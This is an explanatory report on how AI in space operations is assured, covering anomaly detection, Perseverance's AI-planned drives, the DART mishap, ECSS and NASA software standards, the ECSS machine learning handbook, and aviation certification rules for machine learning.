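# Benchmarks, safety cases and reliability standards for AI in space operations

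## What is AI used for in space operations, and why is it hard to show that it is safe?

AI-enabled space operations use machine learning or other forms of artificial intelligence to help run spacecraft, from the ground or on board. Running a spacecraft means checking its health, deciding what it does next, pointing it, moving it and keeping it clear of other objects. For most of the space age, people in control centres did this with conventional software, which follows explicit rules that programmers wrote and other engineers could read. A machine-learning component gets its behaviour from data or simulation, so engineers have far fewer explicit rules to read.

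Autonomy is the ability of a system to choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. It is separate from machine learning, since a spacecraft can be autonomous without any learned components, and a learned model in a control centre may only make suggestions. Both kinds of system need assurance, which is the work of establishing justified confidence that a system meets its safety and reliability requirements. Engineers have no agreed way to do this for learned components in space.

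### The main uses

A spacecraft sends down telemetry, a stream of readings such as temperatures, voltages and wheel speeds, and software can help operators notice when a reading looks wrong. The data make this difficult. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes them as noisy, irregular and highly imbalanced, meaning that faults make up a tiny share of the record. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* that operators rarely have labelled examples of past faults from which a detector might learn. A detector can run in the control centre or on the spacecraft. On board it reacts almost at once, but *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) stresses how little computing power space-grade hardware offers. A missed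 fault can lead to the loss of the spacecraft. A single false alarm is less serious, but frequent ones can make people stop using the detector. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, cite research in which frequent false alarms led pilots to switch off critical warning systems.

Planning and scheduling software fits observations, drives and other activities into the time and energy available. Much of this happens on the ground, but NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars has done part of it itself since 5 October 2023. Before then, a team on Earth set the times of the rover's activities in advance. The On Board Planner now adjusts the schedule to conditions on Mars and to how long each activity actually took (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). It does so about 16 times a day (Chien, 2026, *Trusted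 AI on Mars*). *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports that the planner has raised scientific productivity by more than 10%. The planner is an older kind of AI that searches through possible schedules and does not learn from data. A bad schedule usually wastes an observation, but one that uses too much energy could endanger a rover worth billions of dollars.

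Judging position from images matters most near another object or the ground, where a wrong estimate of distance can cause a crash. At that range it generally has to happen on board, because the image is out of date before controllers on Earth can respond. Perseverance's AutoNav system uses images this way to steer around obstacles. People still make the larger decisions. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes how two independent guidance systems could handle the OSIRIS-REx probe's final approach when it took a sample from the asteroid Bennu, but the team on Earth chose the site and confirmed the collection.

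Steering covers both turning a spacecraft (attitude control) and moving it. Much research on steering uses reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error in a simulator on the ground, guided by a numerical reward. The trained network is usually small enough to run on board. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 papers on such uses, from pointing and landing to coordinating fleets, and finds that the evidence still comes mostly from simulation. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a learned attitude controller in orbit, and suggests that early experiments have kept to turning because it is easier to train and safer to test. Turning puts power and communication at risk, since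 solar panels and antennas have to point the right way, but Hobbs and colleagues judge this manageable compared with the risks of moving.

A manageable loss can still be a large one. Controllers lost contact with the Lunar Trailblazer probe the day after its launch in February 2025. The Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board (2026) reported that the probe's solar arrays had pointed away from the Sun and that it had gone cold, with little power and no attitude control. It could not make the manoeuvres needed to reach its orbit around the Moon. Controllers listened for a signal until July and then gave up.

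Collision avoidance begins with a prediction that two objects will pass close to each other. The operator estimates the probability of collision from tracking data and its uncertainty, and moves the satellite if that probability exceeds a threshold. People have traditionally handled these warnings one by one. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) calls that unsustainable as orbits fill up, and describes a European Space Agency prototype that automates everything from risk assessment to the manoeuvre. Such software can run on the satellite or on the ground. Even a correct output does not guarantee safety, because a manoeuvre only lowers the estimated probability of collision for one encounter, as *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) points out. A wrong output can waste fuel or put the satellite on course to hit an object it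 would otherwise have missed.

### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that a generative AI model had planned. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, too far for anyone to steer a rover in real time, so for 28 years human drivers have studied the terrain and sent waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. According to NASA, its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave this task to Claude, an Anthropic model that can interpret images as well as text, for the December drives. Claude used orbital photographs and terrain-slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints.

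The model ran on Earth, and engineers checked its drive commands before sending them to the rover. They ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that this simulation, which the mission uses every day, also projected the rover's positions and looked for hazards. JPL's engineers then made minor changes to the route. At one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. Claude had not seen those pictures, which seems to conflict with NASA's statement that the AI used the same imagery as human planners. Sand is a serious hazard on Mars, where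 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

The success is therefore evidence about the whole chain of model, simulator, drivers and onboard navigation, and much weaker evidence about the model alone. There were only two drives, and the checks were there to catch a bad route before the rover could follow it.

### DART: a failure without machine learning

NASA's $110 million Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) was meant to approach a communications satellite called MUBLCOM without help from the ground. It launched on 15 April 2005 and hit MUBLCOM less than eleven hours later. Its software had no learned components and was mostly a timed sequence of fixed commands, a design the contractor had reused from a launch rocket. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* attributes the accident to a chain of rather small errors.

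DART's navigation software compared its estimate of position and speed with sensor readings. When the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again from the GPS receiver. But the receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. The team had never installed the fix for this known bug, so every restart brought the error back and led to another restart, about once every three minutes. The simulations before launch did not reveal the problem, because the simulated receiver measured velocity perfectly.

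The loop kept going only because of one more fault, in a setting called the gain, which determined how heavily the software weighted its own estimate against the measurements. The team had lowered the gain late in development and, under pressure to launch on schedule, had not tested the change properly. Investigators showed that the original setting would have stopped the loop.

The false data caused DART to fire its thrusters needlessly, which used up fuel, and to miss a waypoint, an imaginary sphere 6.3 metres in radius, by less than two metres. Passing through that sphere would have switched on the close-range sensor's distance measurements. Without them, DART kept steering accurately towards MUBLCOM but had no good measure of how far away it was. Its collision-avoidance function activated 83 seconds before impact, but it depended on the same navigation data. At impact, DART was closing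 at 1.5 metres per second, while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating. Ground staff had seen the fuel running down but could do nothing because DART could not receive commands.

The DART investigators recommended that engineers check simulators as rigorously as the flight software they validate, and that similar spacecraft in future carry collision sensors fully independent of their main navigation sensors. Both recommendations apply at least as strongly to a neural network. But a network would probably have made the inquiry harder. The investigators could read DART's code, find where the bad velocity entered and identify the setting that kept the loop going. With a trained network, they could have rerun the flight but could not have got a comparable explanation from the weights.

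DART also shows the difference between reliability and safety. Reliability is the ability to do the required job for the required time, and safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. DART was unreliable because it met none of the 14 requirements of its close-approach phase and retired less than halfway through a 24-hour mission. It was unsafe because it struck another satellite, MUBLCOM, even though MUBLCOM survived and returned to service. If DART had run out of fuel at its planned position three kilometres behind MUBLCOM and stayed clear, the mission would have failed safely.

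### Why space is a hard case

Many spacecraft, such as the Perseverance rover and the DART asteroid probe, are one of a kind, so engineers cannot measure their reliability by counting failures across a fleet, as a carmaker can. Large constellations of near-identical satellites are an exception, but experience with them does not transfer easily to a lander or a servicing craft. Damaged spacecraft can also almost never be repaired. Hobbs and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper that learning from failed attempts may be acceptable for robots on Earth but is much less so in space.

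Spacecraft far from Earth also cannot get help quickly. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, and a lander on Jupiter's moon Europa might be able to talk to Earth for only about 40 hours in every 85. When something goes wrong, a spacecraft traditionally enters safe mode, in which it switches off whatever it does not need, keeps its radio link and waits for instructions. Touma and colleagues argue that a Europa lander would not have time to wait, because its battery is finite and radiation would steadily damage it. Safe mode is also risky a few metres from another satellite, because a spacecraft that only waits may drift into it.

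Radiation can damage the learned component itself. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) gives the example of a network that detects wildfires with 94.2% accuracy in ground tests. That figure holds for conditions like those in the training data. Once radiation has altered some of the stored weights, the spacecraft is running a different network. The paper concludes that no analysis before launch can characterise this altered network, which goes too far, because engineers can deliberately corrupt weights on the ground and measure the effect. But they can test only a sample of the possible corruptions, and the original accuracy figure covers none of them.

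Finally, a failure in orbit may harm people who had no part in the decision to fly, because a collision produces debris that threatens everyone who uses nearby orbits. *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) estimates that if all satellites suddenly stopped manoeuvring, there would be a 17% chance within 24 hours of a close approach that could lead to a collision between two catalogued objects. The estimate relies on assumptions about the size of the objects, and the risk could be lower, but the result still shows how much each satellite's safety now depends on other operators' systems continuing to work.

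### The trust gap

These conditions produce a deadlock that Hobbs and colleagues call the "trust gap". Autonomous systems have had too little testing for operators to trust them, so operators give them few chances to be tested extensively. Much of the reasoning here comes from Hobbs and colleagues' 2022 paper. No laboratory can fully reproduce space, so some of the evidence has to come from orbit. Tests in orbit are expensive, and a mistake could start a chain of collisions, so few people are willing to fly a prototype purely to test it.

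Conventional verification and validation (checking that a system meets its specification, and that the specification meets the real need) is not enough to show that AI is safe. It concentrates on whether the code runs correctly on the flight hardware, often with recorded data as input. Recorded data does not change in response to the system's actions, so if a controller turns the spacecraft the wrong way, the next reading will not show the consequences. Mathematical proofs about neural networks exist, but Hobbs and colleagues consider them impractical for complex spacecraft control because they work only for small problems over short periods.

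Operators' trust in a system has to match what it can do, because too much trust leads them to use it where its assumptions fail, and too little leads them to leave a good system switched off. Perseverance's planner suggests that this match is possible. JPL introduced the planner in stages while training its operators, and by December 2025 it had carried out more than 12,000 activities. The precedent is limited, however, because the planner contains searchable logic instead of learned behaviour, and a mistake on Mars does not create debris that threatens other operators' spacecraft.

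### Benchmarks, standards, safety cases and reliability figures

*Space AI* (Wang, 2025), a survey of the field, calls for common benchmarks, reliability standards and safety cases. Each is used to answer a different question, though people often mention them together.

| Term | Meaning | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules | How does this system compare with others on the same tasks? |
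| Standard | A document of requirements that a contract or regulator can impose | What must the developer do or demonstrate? |
| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment | Why should anyone believe that this system is safe enough here? |
| Reliability figure | A failure rate or probability of success, for stated conditions and a stated period | How often will it fail? |

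Benchmarks, failure rates, safety cases and standards cannot replace one another. A fault detector may score highest on a benchmark built from one satellite's telemetry and still miss faults on a satellite with different hardware. Even when failures are rare, the failure rate does not show whether one would lose a photograph or cause a collision. A safety case can use both benchmark results and failure rates as evidence, but it must also explain why they apply to the spacecraft in question. If a standard was written only for hand-written code, a developer can meet every requirement and still learn little about a neural network.

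## What do space software standards require, and how far do they cover machine learning?

Most of Europe's common rules for space software come from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), in which the European Space Agency (ESA), national space agencies and industry associations write standards together. An ECSS standard binds a supplier only when a customer, such as ESA, puts it into a contract. The standard can first be tailored by dropping or changing requirements that do not suit the project.

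Two ECSS standards govern software on spacecraft and in control centres. *Space engineering Software* (2025) sets out how a supplier must specify, design, test and maintain the software. *Software product assurance* (2025) sets out how the supplier must show that this work deserves confidence. The current versions of both date from 30 April 2025. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) covers components built with machine learning, but it only gives advice, which a supplier can ignore unless the customer writes it into the contract.

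### From the worst failure to a category

ECSS requires more checking where a failure could do more harm. Engineers assign each function of a spacecraft, such as docking, one of four severities based on the worst outcome if it failed. A catastrophic failure could kill someone or destroy the system. A critical failure could end the mission or badly damage another craft that works with the spacecraft. Major and minor failures only degrade the mission. Distinguishing between the top two takes some judgement. In its handbook's worked examples, ECSS rates a lunar lander's crash as probably critical and a collision between two spacecraft during a rendezvous as catastrophic.

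How rigorously a supplier must develop software depends on its criticality category, from A (highest) to D. The category depends on how severe the effects of a software failure could be and whether there is a compensating provision, meaning independent hardware, software or a procedure that prevents the worst effect.

| Worst effect of a failure | Category with nothing behind the software | Category with a compensating provision | Category of the provision, if it is software |
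|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | B | A |
| Critical | B | C | B |
| Major | C | D | C |
| Minor or negligible | D | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Suppose a program estimates the distance to another satellite during docking, and the thrusters fire according to its estimate. A bad estimate could cause a collision, which is catastrophic, so without a safeguard the program is category A. Engineers can lower it to category B by adding a separate range sensor with a circuit that stops the approach, or by having ground controllers monitor the approach and order a retreat. They can also write a second program that checks the first and aborts when it detects a problem, but the second program is then category A. This can still be worthwhile, because a program that only detects danger and backs the spacecraft away can be much simpler than one that docks it.

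The provision has to work when the main software fails. DART's collision-avoidance function used the same false data as its navigation, and controllers had no way to send the spacecraft commands.

Safeguards can lower the category by only one step, however many engineers add, so software in a function that could fail catastrophically never falls below B. If a fault in one component could spread to a more critical one, for instance through shared memory, ECSS requires the supplier to put both in the higher category. For example, if a docking program could overwrite the memory of the program that guards it, both would be category A. Suppliers can avoid this by running the programs on separate computers or isolating them on one computer.

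### What suppliers must check

The basic duty is traceability. A supplier must trace each spacecraft-level requirement through the software design to individual pieces of code, and justify any code that doesn't trace back to a requirement.

The supplier also has to measure how much of the code the tests have exercised, and the required coverage depends on the software's category. For example, a docking program might have a rule to back away if the target is closer than 10 metres and the closing speed is above 0.2 metres per second. One test in which both conditions hold runs the command, which gives statement coverage. Adding a second test in which the program does not back away gives decision coverage, because the decision has now gone both ways. ECSS requires 100% of both for categories A and B. Category A also needs evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes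 three tests, one with both conditions true, one with only the distance condition true, and one with only the speed condition true. For categories C and D, the supplier and customer agree on the figures. If tests cannot reach some of the code, the supplier has to analyse or inspect it.

ECSS calls software in categories A, B and C critical, and the supplier must choose, justify and apply further measures for it. ECSS gives examples of these measures rather than a fixed list, such as reading all of the source code, using only a safe subset of a programming language, proving properties mathematically, and having someone independent run or witness the tests. The supplier must also repeat tests after any change to the tools that generate the executable program, and remove code that can never run.

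These checks find many mistakes in hand-written code, but they are weaker at finding errors in the numbers the code uses, and a neural network consists almost entirely of such numbers. For example, tests could have run every line and every decision in DART's software and still left the wrong gain setting in place.

### Where the assumptions fail

Formally, the standards cover neural networks. ECSS defines software as instructions and data that run on a processing unit, and gives a neural network's configuration data as an example. A supplier therefore cannot exempt a network's weights by arguing that they are only data. Networks built into an FPGA, a type of reprogrammable chip, are an exception, because the files that configure these chips do not count as software and have a separate ECSS standard. The 2025 definitions also count code from a generative model as manually written.

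The prescribed checks do not work well on learned software. ECSS states in its handbook that suppliers cannot currently verify and validate machine learning for critical applications using the standard requirements, which suit deterministic control algorithms. "Deterministic" is slightly misleading here because, as ECSS explains later in the handbook, most trained networks with fixed weights always give the same output for the same input. Training does involve chance, so the same data and procedure can produce a different network each time. Once the network is flying, engineers cannot tell in advance how it will respond to an input unlike those they tested.

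Requirements are hard to trace through a neural network. A supplier can trace "estimate the distance to within 2%" to the network as a whole, but no further, because no identifiable group of weights handles shadows or glare. The requirements are also often incomplete, because engineers tend to choose machine learning for problems they cannot fully specify, such as recognising a tumbling satellite in any light. The training data then supply much of the specification. If they contain no pictures of the satellite with the Sun behind it, a requirement is in effect missing, but the traceability documents will still look complete.

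Reading the code does not reveal much either. The program that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds, and it would look the same for a network that docks safely and one that crashes, because the difference is in the weights. ECSS accepts that inspecting code makes no sense for the more complex models. Developers can use other tools, such as ones that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an answer, but according to the handbook these give only a partial understanding.

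Test coverage fails in a more misleading way, because the supplier can easily achieve it. A simple network performs the same sequence of calculations on every image, so testing it on a few images may run every statement and take every decision both ways. The supplier could then report 100% coverage after testing almost none of the behaviour that matters. The handbook suggests using neuron coverage instead, which is the share of the network's units that at least one test input activates. This is more informative but still weak, because a network's answer depends on how its units act in combination, and tests can activate every unit without coming near the combination that causes a crash.

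The two fields also express confidence differently. Safety engineers work with targets such as a probability of catastrophe below one in a billion per flight hour. Machine-learning developers often use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a detector's alarms that are correct with the share of real events that it finds. As a rule of thumb, the handbook considers a score above 0.9 very good. A detector could score 0.9 with one in ten of its alarms false and one in ten real faults missed. That may be acceptable for a tool that advises operators, but converting the score into a failure rate per hour requires knowing how often difficult cases arise and whether errors cluster.

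ECSS recommends special treatment only for machine learning and for rule-based systems whose logic a decision tree cannot easily describe. It considers that engineers can inspect and test ordinary rule-based systems under the existing standards.

### What the machine learning handbook advises

Airbus led the working group that wrote the handbook. The other members were ESA, the software company MathWorks, Spacebel, ArianeGroup and the French and German space agencies, according to ESA's presentation of the project, *ECSS-E-HB-40-02A Machine Learning Qualification Handbook*. The handbook, published on 15 November 2024, advises suppliers to follow the ordinary software standards as far as they can and omit only the activities that are impossible for learned software. It covers categories B, C and D, but not A.

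ECSS suggests that before any training, developers first ask whether they need machine learning, since equations that already describe the problem are generally a better choice. If they use it, they should define the operational domain, which is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a docking camera, this might include the lighting, the background and the distance to the target. Developers can then compare their data with this domain to look for gaps, and hold a "data readiness review" before choosing a model.

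Developers then divide the data into a training set, a validation set for tuning the model, and a test set for the final evaluation. A common split for fewer than 10,000 examples is 80%, 10% and 10%, which leaves under 1,000 for testing. Developers should use the test set only once and keep artificially altered copies of images out of it. They should also watch for leakage, in which information from the test set enters training and inflates the results.

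Real data are scarce in space projects, often because the spacecraft has not yet flown or because the owner will not share the data. Developers therefore rely heavily on simulators and laboratory images. The handbook describes the difference between real data and the output of a high-fidelity simulator as generally very limited, "albeit hard to quantify". But if the difference is hard to measure, developers have little basis for concluding that it is small.

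For training, ECSS recommends starting with the simplest model that might do the job and moving to a more complex one only if the simple one falls short. Developers should record the models they tried, the data and the exact software versions, so that someone else could reproduce the choice of model. They can also measure how well human experts or existing software do the same task, to get a rough idea of the best performance they can expect.

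The testing chapter covers more than average scores. Developers can test difficult subsets separately, such as images taken in low light, because a good average may hide poor results there. They can feed the network inputs from outside its operational domain, add noise, or construct images designed to cause errors. They can also flip bits in the stored weights to imitate radiation damage. If they compress the network to fit a spacecraft's computer, they should test it again, since the compressed version will fly. Some of its properties, such as speed and power consumption, can be measured only on the flight hardware.

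Mathematical proof would be stronger evidence than any of these tests. Researchers can sometimes prove that a network's output stays within safe limits for every input in a given range, or that a small disturbance will not change its answer. But the handbook notes that such proofs are difficult for all but trivial networks and can take more computing power than training did. It still predicts that better methods will eventually allow safety-critical AI functions to be used on their own. It gives no date, and its description of the current state of the field gives little reason to expect this soon.

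Failure analysis then moves from the network to the whole spacecraft. Engineers treat the learned model as a black box and ask what would happen if it produced no answer, a wrong answer or a late one, or if it received faulty input. In the handbook's example, a network estimates a lunar lander's height so that the engine can fire at the right time. Firing too early wastes fuel, which may be tolerable, but firing too late destroys the lander. Engineers can see from this which error they most need to guard against, but not how often the network will make it. The analysis also groups every way a network can misread an image under the single entry "performed wrongly".

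For any failure that could end the mission or do worse, the ECSS handbook recommends considering protection, usually a "safety cage" of conventional checks around the network. It also advises against using one machine-learning instance to compensate for another, because both may fail from a common cause. For example, two networks that learned from the same simulator may misjudge the same unfamiliar scene. Networks with different sensors and training data might fail independently, but the supplier would have to demonstrate this, and the handbook contains no method for doing so. The advice seems right for dangerous functions but perhaps too cautious for minor ones.

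After launch, operators should watch for drift, for example when an ageing camera produces darker images than those the network was trained on. ECSS generally advises against letting a network retrain itself in orbit. It prefers that developers retrain the network on the ground and run the new version alongside the old one before relying on it.

The handbook covers good practice thoroughly but gives little basis for accepting or rejecting a system. It draws a few distinctions between categories, such as advising that category B networks share as little hardware as possible with their safeguards, but it sets no minimum accuracy or number of tests for any category. ECSS acknowledges that space agencies have no finished standard for AI and that each project has to define its own. Two suppliers could therefore follow the handbook closely and still produce evidence that a customer could not compare.

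### Conventional engineering keeps the hardest job

Together, the exclusion of category A and the advice against compensating for one network with another greatly restrict how a neural network could be used for a task like docking. If the docking program were a neural network without a compensating provision, it would be category A and outside the handbook's scope. To come within scope, it would need a provision that lowers it to category B. If that provision were software, it would itself be category A, so it could not be a learned component either. The remaining options are conventional software of category A, hardware, or a procedure that people carry out.

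The handbook describes a rendezvous of this kind. A network estimates the distance to the target from camera images, and a Kalman filter calculates the range within which that distance should lie. The filter is a conventional method that combines a model of motion with measurements. If the network's estimate falls outside the range, the spacecraft can switch to its other sensors or move away. Under the category rules, the filter would be category A if it were the only provision. The protection depends on which measurements the filter uses, and the handbook does not specify them in this example. If they came mainly from the network, a slowly growing error in the network's estimates could shift the filter's range too, and the check might miss it.

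This arrangement lets a learned component do the precise work while a simpler system monitors for danger. It works only if the simpler system can detect the danger. A laser rangefinder can show that the target is too close, but it may miss a loose cable in the spacecraft's path. If only a network can identify the cable in an image, the only safeguard left is a person, and a person on Earth may see the image too late. The handbook's only other option in such cases is not to use the network.

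The limits are looser for failures that would end the mission without being catastrophic. Software in such a function is category B even if nothing else would compensate for its failure, and the handbook covers category B. ECSS recommends that engineers consider adding such protection, but the category rules do not require it. Under these rules, a customer could accept a neural network whose failure alone would cause the loss of a spacecraft on its way to another planet.

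### NASA's requirements and advice

NASA also separates its requirements from its advice. Its binding software rules, NPR 7150.2D (2022), sort software into classes by use, from Class A for spacecraft that carry people to Class F for office computing. NASA's Class A is therefore not equivalent to ECSS's category A. NASA decides separately whether software is safety-critical, and software in a lower class can still be safety-critical.

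Safety-critical software needs 100% coverage of the strictest kind, which ECSS also requires for category A. Its components must also score 15 or less for cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, unless an authorised person approves an exception. The code that runs a neural network can meet both requirements however erratically the network behaves. The rule that no single software event or action may set off an identified hazard carries over to machine learning much better, because it applies whether a programmer or a training process produced the software. It leads to much the same design as the European rules, with an independent safeguard between a learned component and disaster.

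A companion standard, NASA-STD-8739.8B, is also binding. It gives assurance staff tasks that correspond to the engineering requirements, so that someone other than the developers checks the work. NASA's specific guidance on AI is in its software engineering handbook, in topic 7.25 for engineers and topic 8.25 for assurance staff. Both topics are advisory, so a NASA project that uses a neural network must meet requirements written with conventional code in mind but has only recommendations for the parts specific to machine learning.

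### Moves towards a binding standard

A chart of ECSS documents, ECSS (2025), lists a full standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, "Machine learning software engineering, verification and validation", among new documents in production or planned as of October 2025. The handbook is still in its first issue, from November 2024, according to the list of active documents in ECSS's *Space engineering*. A standard could turn the handbook's advice into requirements that a customer can impose. ECSS would also have to decide what the handbook leaves open, above all how much evidence is enough for each category and whether category A should remain closed to learned software.

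More independent checking would solve only part of this problem. When a project warrants independent software verification, ECSS already requires a qualified and independent organisation to do it. A second team could well catch leaked test data or a badly chosen operational domain, because developers easily overlook such mistakes of their own. But that team couldn't interpret the model's weights either, and it would have the same shortage of real images.

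ESA has a project to establish a framework for verifying and validating machine learning, which its team regards as a step towards extending the handbook and creating an industry-wide standard. The team is trying the process on telemetry anomaly detection, navigation from camera images and Earth observation. In all three, the network interprets data but does not choose manoeuvres. The handbook concentrates on models that learn from collected examples and gives only a short account of reinforcement learning, which much of the research on steering spacecraft uses. There is therefore least guidance for learned controllers, whose mistakes can move a spacecraft directly.

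## Can the rules for aircraft and rocket launches be carried over to spacecraft AI?

Aviation and rocket launching have gone further than orbital spaceflight in deciding when to trust automation. Aviation regulators approve safety-critical equipment before an aircraft may carry it, and they are working out with industry what evidence to require for a neural network. American launch authorities let an onboard computer destroy a rocket without a human command. Spacecraft engineers can borrow from both fields, but the aviation rules for machine learning are unfinished, and the onboard computers that can destroy a rocket don't use machine learning.

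### The joint aviation standard

EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, and SAE International, an American standards body, are writing the aviation industry's main document on machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Their joint committee dates from 2019 and includes companies, regulators and universities, according to their presentation to the US regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). As an aerospace recommended practice (ARP), the document will not bind anyone by itself. It will gain force if regulators accept it as a way of meeting their rules, as they did with DO-178C, the standard for conventional airborne software.

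The committee began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), known as the Statement of Concerns, which explains why the older standards could not simply be applied. Aviation's standards, like the European space standards, assume that requirements are written in advance, that people can understand the design, and that code traces back to the requirements. The committee found that a trained network breaks these assumptions.

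The committee also worried about gaps in training data and about how a network connects to the equipment around it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers usually describe a network's performance in probabilities, while the surrounding systems are deterministic. The designers of those systems therefore have to allow for uncertainty they never had to consider before.

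The draft sets out a development process shaped like a W. Conventional aviation projects follow a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to detailed design and then back up through tests, checking each level against the matching requirements. The draft adds a second V for the machine learning. The draft's basic unit is the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models and the data processing needed to run them.

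For a network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, developers start the first V by writing requirements for the constituent, including how accurate its recommendations must be. They then prepare the data, train the model and verify the result. In the second V, they turn the trained model into software or hardware for the aircraft, using the existing standards for each. Between the two Vs, they have to make sure the model will perform as well on the aircraft's computer as it did on the machines used to train it. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that tests of individual software or hardware items cannot establish this, so engineers have to assess the model again inside the larger system.

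The first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and the model must stop learning before it enters service. Aviation grades equipment from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The first issue goes no higher than level C, where a failure might greatly increase the crew's workload but would not be expected to kill anyone. The European space handbook goes further, up to category B, which can include the loss of a whole mission.

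Reinforcement learning, which much of the research on steering spacecraft uses, has to wait for a second issue.

As of early December 2026, ED-324 has not been published. SAE's first ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited outside comments from 1 August to mid-September, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, now lists a new target of 31 December 2026 and a meeting on 7 December. It also lists a target of 30 June 2027 for a report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning. Spacecraft developers who follow ED-324 now are working from a draft that may still change.

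### What the regulators accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it shares work with people, using three levels plus a Level 0 for AI that has no link to decisions (EASA, 2026). The spacecraft examples below are rough equivalents.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Similar use in space |
|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | Helps people gather information, analyse it or decide | A fault detector that alerts controllers |
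| 2, cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Collision-avoidance software whose manoeuvres an operator can stop |
| 3, advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A lander working out of contact with Earth |

These AI levels describe the human's role, not the danger, so a project needs both an AI level and a safety level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first refuse learned components at safety levels A and B, even when a person supervises them.

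EASA published its first proposed AI rules on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA also planned a second proposal, due in 2026, to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*).

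In June 2026 EASA issued a draft concept paper that extends its advisory guidance beyond its proposed rules, to reinforcement learning and Level 3. The draft is therefore closer to the needs of spacecraft than ED-324 or the proposed rules, but it is also the least settled of the three.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The FAA intends to start with learned AI in minor roles. It holds the designer and developer, "not the AI itself", responsible for meeting requirements, as quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

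Collins Aerospace built the altitude adviser, a small neural network, to replace a slower conventional algorithm. It deliberately chose a function at level D, where a mistake has only minor effects. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational domain, the history of its data and training, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed in writing on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that existing processes can certify new kinds of algorithm. The example proves this only for an adviser that a pilot can ignore. Nobody has yet shown that the same approach would work for a network that controls the aircraft.

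The FAA also has a substantive objection to ED-324, which is that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model instead of on how the finished model behaves. It wants requirements, and evidence from the deployed system, on six characteristics:

- how precisely the model's output matches the known answers
- what it does both inside and outside its operational domain
- its expected error in use
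- the statistical confidence in its output
- how much the output shifts when the input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

This disagreement matters even more in space. A supplier could follow a good process perfectly, train a docking network on simulated images, and still deliver a network that misreads the real satellite. The FAA's approach is more likely to reveal the problem, but only if somebody has realistic test images. A process standard is easier for a space project to meet, partly because it doesn't require those images.

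### How a rocket decides to destroy itself

A rocket that veers off course can threaten people many kilometres away. For decades, safety officers in the United States watched each launch on tracking displays and could send a radio command to destroy the vehicle. An autonomous flight termination system makes that decision on board the rocket. Its first operational use in the United States was on a SpaceX Falcon 9 in February 2017.

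People make most of the judgements before launch. Analysts work out where debris would fall if the rocket failed at different points, compare this with where people are, and draw limits that the rocket must not cross. Engineers load these limits into the onboard computer as rules. During flight, satellite navigation and inertial sensors supply the rocket's position and velocity. The computer uses these to calculate the instantaneous impact point, where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment.

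An early NASA design had four kinds of rule: a limit on a measured value, a boundary on the map, a gate that the rocket had to pass through, and a limit on how long it could fly without valid tracking data. If the impact point drifts towards a coastal town and crosses the boundary, the computer orders the rocket's destruction, whatever the rocket's own guidance system calculates. If the computer loses track of the rocket, it allows the flight to continue only for as long as the rocket would need to become dangerous. DART had no comparable limit and kept flying for hours on bad data.

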